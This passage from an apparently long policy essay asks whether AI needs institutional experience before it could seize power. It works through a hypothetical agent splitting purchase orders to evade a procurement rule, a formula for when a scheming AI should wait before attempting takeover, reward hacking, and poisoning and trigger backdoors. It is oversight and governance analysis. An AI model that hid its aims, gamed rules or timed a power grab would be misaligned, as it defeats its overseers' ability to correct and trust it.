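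Neither trend measures experience. The survey counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a firm with a hundred agents. Task length shows what a model can do on tests, mostly in software, where a program can score the result. A model could improve on these tests for years without learning why a finance officer sends back a form.

Deploying more agents also can't shorten the time an institutional process takes. A million agents can observe many budget rounds at once, but each round still takes a year. If the developer then needs six months to collect the records and to train, test and release a new model, that model arrives 18 months after the round began. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, and the new model would be far more capable than the one that did the work. Until its release, the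 most capable models would have great technical skill but almost no experience of how budgets change hands, so an attempt to acquire power during that period would come before the experience.

### Practising in offices that don't exist

A developer that doesn't want to wait could simulate offices. It could write a program with a purchasing system, a mailbox and a few colleagues played by language models, then let an agent practise in 10,000 copies, each with different unwritten rules. A simulated budget year might take an hour. The developer wouldn't need customers' permission, and mistakes such as offending a director wouldn't affect a real organisation.

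This might teach an agent to look for unwritten deadlines, though not the September rule. Whether the skill works in real offices depends on how realistic the simulated colleagues are. Colleagues based on text can't reveal facts about institutions that the text leaves out. If the text describes office life well enough to make them realistic, the barrier that sceptics describe was never very high.

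Practice could still help, because a model can know about negotiation without being good at it. Polanyi's medical student knew the symptoms from the textbook but still needed to see patients. A model that has read thousands of accounts of office politics might learn to apply them by practising against even a crude opponent. It could also learn reward hacking. When Cotra's Alex practises giving business advice, part of its reward depends on how reasonable the advice sounds to the judges, so it could learn to sound reasonable without giving better advice.

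Gaps in a simulation matter more for long plans than for short ones. Suppose a simulation includes 80 per cent of the obstacles that come up in real offices. If a purchase runs into two obstacles, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) that the simulation included both. If a plan to take over a department runs into ten, the chance that it included them all is 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). A good agent will get past some obstacles it has never seen, so these aren't success rates. But they suggest that simulation will replace deployment for routine work well before it does for contests over power.

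### Learning on arrival

The other way for an AI to skip deployment is to learn so fast that earlier experience hardly matters. Carlsmith suggests that for tasks with too little data to learn from directly, such as being an effective chief executive, developers may need to build general-purpose systems and then adapt them. He adds that the most efficient route to widespread automation may be agents that can learn almost any new task very quickly. If so, the scarcity of institutional data would give developers a commercial reason to build AI that needs little of it.

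*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how fast agents learn on the job. The team, at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, gave agents 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average. Agents worked on each for at least 12 hours and could repeatedly submit their work to a hidden judge that returned a score or comments. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents kept what they learned in their context and files.

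Averaged over all the tasks, the best score S that an agent had reached after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the score it would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it needs to get halfway there, and β is how sharply it improves around that point. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models, had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. Some of the first 39 reflect what it could do at the outset, but most of the improvement still came early.

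The researchers compared generations of models by measuring how much each improved in two hours on 18 tasks. They chose tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line fitted to the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months.

The result is striking, but it rests on 18 tasks and less than eight months. The trend also can't continue for long on these tasks, because no model can gain more than 93 points from a starting score of 7. And even if two models score the same on their first attempt, the newer one may know more about the subject and not get to use that knowledge until the fifth try, which would look like faster learning.

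Another experiment separated the effect of learning from luck. Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, either for 12 continuous hours or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts reached 36.1. Experience therefore added about 7 points, much less than the total improvement.

Learning is harder in an office than on these tasks. In one case study, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal submitted its work 224 times, and only 27 of the submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The finance officer won't read that many drafts. *EdgeBench* also counts only the best result so far, so a bad submission wastes time but doesn't lower the agent's score, whereas the director at the transport agency will remember a bad message. Even the 19 office tasks, where agents get several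 rounds of comments as they might from a client, have a fixed marking scheme and no person the agent could offend.

The researchers' explanation for the curve suggests a further difference. They think of a task as a network of small parts, in which solving one part helps the agent solve the neighbouring ones. Progress is therefore slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end, when little remains to be solved. They warn that this pattern can break down when a task has strong bottlenecks, which are common in office work. For example, a purchase can't go ahead until somebody has phoned the finance officer, however much else the agent has worked out.

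Faster learning would still weaken the barrier. An agent that needed two examples instead of two hundred could learn the ordinary habits of a new office in days, and its developer wouldn't need anyone else's records. But it would still have to wait until January to learn what happens to requests filed in late September.

### Would an inexperienced AI wait?

Suppose an agent tries to take control of the transport agency's purchasing budget, but files the transfer without making the usual phone call. The finance officer rings the director, and the attempt has failed by lunchtime. It failed because the agent lacked institutional experience, as the sceptics argue, but the developer's response may determine whether the next attempt fails too.

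If a model tries to acquire power and fails, Cotra expects a company that takes only basic precautions to penalise the behaviour in training, and thinks this would probably make the model more patient. The penalty discourages attempts that people can catch and punish, but not one that succeeds before they can respond. The log of the failure also records which step alarmed people, and ordinary work rarely provides that kind of experience. A more careful developer could withdraw the model and keep the log out of training. Carlsmith also expects systems that foresee consequences better to make fewer mistakes that get them caught, unless people get better at catching them.

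A patient AI might not need to fail first. Let p₀ be its chance of success now, p₁ its chance after gaining more experience, and s the chance that it, or a successor with the same aims, is still in a position to act by then. If a failed attempt would end its prospects and it cares only about eventual success, it does better to wait when

s · p₁ > p₀

An AI with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 40 per cent chance in two years does better to wait if s is above 12.5 per cent. Suppose the developer releases four new versions in those two years. If the AI's aims have a 70 per cent chance of surviving each change, s is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, and the AI should wait. If they have a 50 per cent chance, s is about 6 per cent, and it does better to try at once. Frequent retraining could therefore provoke early attempts, though these would usually fail. A rival AI that might move first would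 have the same effect, because it also lowers s.

The calculation assumes an AI that cares about what happens in two years. Alex's training rewards it only for what happens before the current task ends, so it would wait years only if it had goals that extended further than that. Cotra thinks Alex could develop such goals, but rewarding good work doesn't automatically produce them. An AI that gets most of what it wants by doing its job would also have little reason to risk trying to acquire power at any time.

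The AI would also need to know its own chances of success, and inexperience makes that difficult. An AI that learned from the earlier log of budget transfers, which left out transfers that colleagues had talked people out of, might put its chance at 90 per cent and see no reason to wait. Warnings about office politics in its training text might make it more cautious, but it couldn't learn from them which of its plans a colleague would have stopped.

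An AI that did choose to wait could look like any other. Carlsmith notes that a system with aims of its own may want to be deployed because deployment brings influence, which gives it a reason to do well in tests. Once deployed, it could gain experience by doing what its users ask. The transport agency would see an agent that files purchase requests, remembers the phone call and gets better every month. Such an AI would gain the experience before trying to acquire power, unless retraining or a rival made it act sooner.

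## Does gradual deployment also prepare the people who oversee AI?

Staff at the transport agency also learn how its agent behaves as it gains experience in the office. Suppose the agency requires three quotes for any purchase above 25,000 dollars, and the agent splits the 40,000-dollar software licence into two orders of 20,000 to avoid the rule. The finance officer notices and complains. The agency's auditor starts looking for split orders, the developer finds the same trick in other customers' records, and a regulator hears about it while the sums are still small. If AI has to work in institutions to become good at handling them, people should get many such warnings before any AI is skilled enough to take control of an institution.

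Narayanan and Kapoor make a general version of this argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when a developer builds it, which gives institutions and policymakers "many points of leverage". They want institutions to become good at reacting to the unexpected, because they don't expect anyone to foresee the harms. AI companions and the effects of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users) surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted hadn't materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

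Sycophancy is also a clear case of a failure in use that changed a developer's practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised users far too readily. OpenAI said afterwards that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't tested specifically for sycophancy before release. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future launches. The problem came to light quickly because anyone could see the flattery, which isn't true of a split order.

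In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies then paused some of their training or testing. The harm came from tests rather than customers' use, so people need some leverage before deployment too.

The records of such failures can also improve the tools that overseers use. A developer could use logs of split orders to train a monitor, a second model that reads what an agent does and flags anything suspicious. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a related tool, a small model that reads users' reactions and selects which of an agent's attempts it should be trained on. The tool stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the agent couldn't change how it was judged. But when Kongsilp tested the tool on a type of task left out of its training, it mistook between 0.5 and 8.1 per cent of rejections for approval,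 depending on the task, against a target of at most 3 per cent. A monitor trained on purchase requests might similarly do worse on budget disputes.

### Would anyone notice?

Gradual deployment can warn overseers of a problem only if someone notices it. In Kongsilp's main experiments, agents with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters carried out tasks during the day and were trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a customer service simulation, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The tool that judged the attempts interpreted customers' reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

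The models were tiny and the customers simulated, so we shouldn't expect the same percentage in a real office. But real users can't give feedback on things they don't know about either. The newcomer at the transport agency might thank the agent for getting her licence so quickly, without knowing that it had split the order. The developer would then train on misleading feedback, and the auditor would get no warning from her.

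### Testing a model that keeps changing

Test results apply only to the version tested, and a developer that updates as often as Cursor soon replaces that version. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe because someone plants data for it to learn from or because new learning erases its safety training.

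The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Companies that sign it must run tests lighter than a full risk assessment, which can be automated, at trigger points they define by measures such as time or the computing used in training. They must repeat the full assessment if they have reason to think their case that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the change was deliberate, they must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or that they will soon replace. CSET,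 a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code goes far beyond current industry practice.

Developers also write their own safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven companies have followed Anthropic in adopting one. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months and which outside experts review under certain conditions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps both the reports and the reviews. A company that released an update every five hours would release almost 900 updates between two reports six months apart.

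Much therefore depends on which updates count as material. Suppose an agent refuses to split orders in 99 per cent of test cases, and each update lowers that figure by 0.05 percentage points. A test with 1,000 cases is typically off by 0.3 points through chance, so it wouldn't reveal the effect of any single update. But after 400 updates, the agent would refuse in only 79 per cent of cases. At one update every five hours, that would take less than three months. A developer can catch this decline by comparing each version with a fixed old one rather than with the one before it.

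In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose replacing the word "material" with measurable triggers. A large enough change in test scores or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a part such as a safety filter would require public disclosure within a set time. They acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour drifted elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts regularly.

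Customers often can't tell which version of a model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did all the scoring for the study, although a co-author audited the evidence. The technical problem seems solvable. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later whether anything has changed.

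Fixed weights wouldn't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because an agent also acts on its stored notes. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how one poisoned memory can spread errors across sessions while the weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole system that will go live, including its memory, tools and workflows. It also recommends judging a new version by something other than the scores the developer used to select it. Keeta's researchers, by contrast, used the same simulated cases to select and judge their final model.

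Checking every upgrade may not reduce agents' success rate much. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that control a body, in which every unsafe version went live without checks and none did with them. The agents with checked upgrades succeeded about 5.5 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094). But the experiment needed a definition of "unsafe", which is harder to write for purchasing, where one office may allow a split order that another forbids.

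### One bad lesson in every office

Suppose three offices in ten routinely split their orders and nobody there minds. Their records show fast approvals and satisfied staff, so pooled training could spread the practice to the agents in the other seven. Human employees pick up different bad habits, and a new colleague may object to them, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistake everywhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that, for robots, shared versions and feedback loops create correlated failures across sites. But if somebody finds the mistake, a correction to the shared model also reaches every office at once.

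Somebody might also plant bad lessons on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that diluting them in a larger pool of data did not protect against this. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. With 250 such documents the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it failed. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share.

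Frontier models are much larger than these, and gibberish is easy to notice once the trigger appears. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a similar effect. Even so, the result means that adding ten thousand honest offices to the pool may do little to cancel out a dishonest one.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes on the answers, could change the answers a feedback-trained model gave everyone, introducing false facts and insecure code while general test scores hardly moved. The models had 7 billion weights, and in one of the main experiments the planted feedback made up a tenth of a training set of 2,000 examples, a far larger share than one supplier could expect to have in a big developer's training data. But a supplier might want only a small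 change, such as agents that are a little quicker to pay it.

A small change of this kind would be much harder to spot than the best-known early case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours in 2016 because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages in public.

Differential privacy at the level of whole organisations, described earlier, should also limit what any one organisation can plant, though somebody who controlled many accounts could still get round it. Undoing the damage afterwards is expensive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that undoing the poisoning of pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch. A developer can return to an older version much faster, but if the split orders take nine months to discover, the developer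 also loses nine months of useful lessons.

### What a clean record can't tell

A year without trouble naturally makes an office trust its agent. How much it should depends on what the agent did that year. If an agent has completed n tasks without serious misbehaviour, the highest rate of misbehaviour p that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

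For 500 purchase requests, p is 0.6 per cent. For five contested budget transfers, the number the developer in the earlier estimate could study in a year, p is 45 per cent. Another million purchase requests wouldn't lower the 45 per cent figure unless agents behave in budget disputes as they do in purchasing, and nobody can establish that from purchasing records.

The formula also treats misbehaviour as random. Souly and colleagues' tampered models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. A patient AI of the kind described earlier would likewise behave well until it saw a good opportunity to misbehave.

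Routine success may also mislead for less sinister reasons. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. An agent that gets 95 requests in 100 right may look ready for more responsibility, but that success rate doesn't show whether its mistakes are small and predictable.

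An office could test how an agent handles high-stakes situations by staging them, as it stages fire drills, for example with a fake transfer of the purchasing budget. This would produce more cases than waiting for real ones. The results would be less convincing if the agent recognised the exercise, as Cursor's models sometimes recognise simulated environments.

### Who could still check the agent?

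The finance officer can spot a split order because she has handled thousands of normal ones. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's work to be controlling AI. Someone who has only ever supervised an agent would have to do that work without experience like hers.

Evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

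By contrast, the customer support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept some of their improvement when the AI stopped working. Perhaps this is because a suggested reply shows a worker what an expert would say, whereas a marker on a screen means the doctor doesn't have to search. An agent that files requests by itself gives employees even less to learn from, since they may see only that the licence has arrived.

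An office can preserve some skill by leaving part of the work to people. If the transport agency's staff handled one in ten of its 500 yearly requests without the agent, they would practise on 50 requests a year. Comparing these cases with the agent's could also reveal that only the agent splits orders. But the agency would be paying for slower work, which tight budgets and competition discourage.

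### Who learns faster?

However intelligent overseers are, each sees too few of the agents' tasks to recognise a rare fault as a pattern. Suppose 10,000 offices each give an agent 500 tasks a year, and a certain fault appears at random once in 10,000 tasks. The fault will occur about 500 times a year, at least once in about 490 offices but more than once in only about 12. Nearly everyone who notices it will take it for an accident. A developer that can read all the logs will have 500 cases, enough to recognise a pattern and train on it.

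In this example the developer is also the best-placed overseer, and it has good reason to fix faults that annoy customers. It has less reason to look for behaviour that customers like but outsiders would object to, such as split orders. The regulator is not well placed to look for it instead. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the EU's Code, the experts who led the drafting complained that the AI Office had too few people and said they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100. The model therefore probably learns common patterns faster than its overseers where developers may pool records, but both learn slowly where customers keep their records private.

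If overseers shared their reports, the gap would narrow. Even if only one in ten of the cases in this example reached a common database, 50 a year would be enough to show that the fault wasn't an accident. The EU's Code already requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
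| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A split order falls far below all of these. The Code calls for patterns of near misses, but only those connected to a serious incident. An office that wants to know whether others have seen the same odd behaviour needs a database that accepts reports of small failures and that customers can search. *Context Scaling* recommends that each record identify the document, memory, tool result or update that preceded a harmful decision. With that information, an office could tell whether to delete a note or call the developer.

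Scheduled updates would give people time to use such reports. A developer could release an update every three months based on what it had learned from pooled records, and fix dangerous faults at any time. The agency would have three months to learn how each version behaves, and its auditor's findings would still apply to the agent on her screen. Customers would live with ordinary mistakes for longer. A developer that waited would also risk losing business to one that didn't, so the schedule probably needs an industry agreement or a rule.

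Outsiders could also check what a model has been learning from. Under the Code, independent evaluators should get access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). This access helps them find out what a model will do, but they would need the training records to see which ones it learned to split orders from. The Code lists reviewing training data for signs of tampering as one method developers can use, and an outside auditor could do the same on the developer's premises without taking away any customer's files.

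Auditors can't examine records that no longer exist, and the Code's drafters warn that the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows it matters. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had completed an internal study of how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators, but it also leaves more data that a developer might later want to train on. Customers could instead keep the logs themselves and open them only for oversight, as US federal agencies will be able to do with the audit trails they get under the new GSA clause. If agencies compared those trails, they could find faults that no single agency would recognise, even where their contracts bar the vendor from training on the records.
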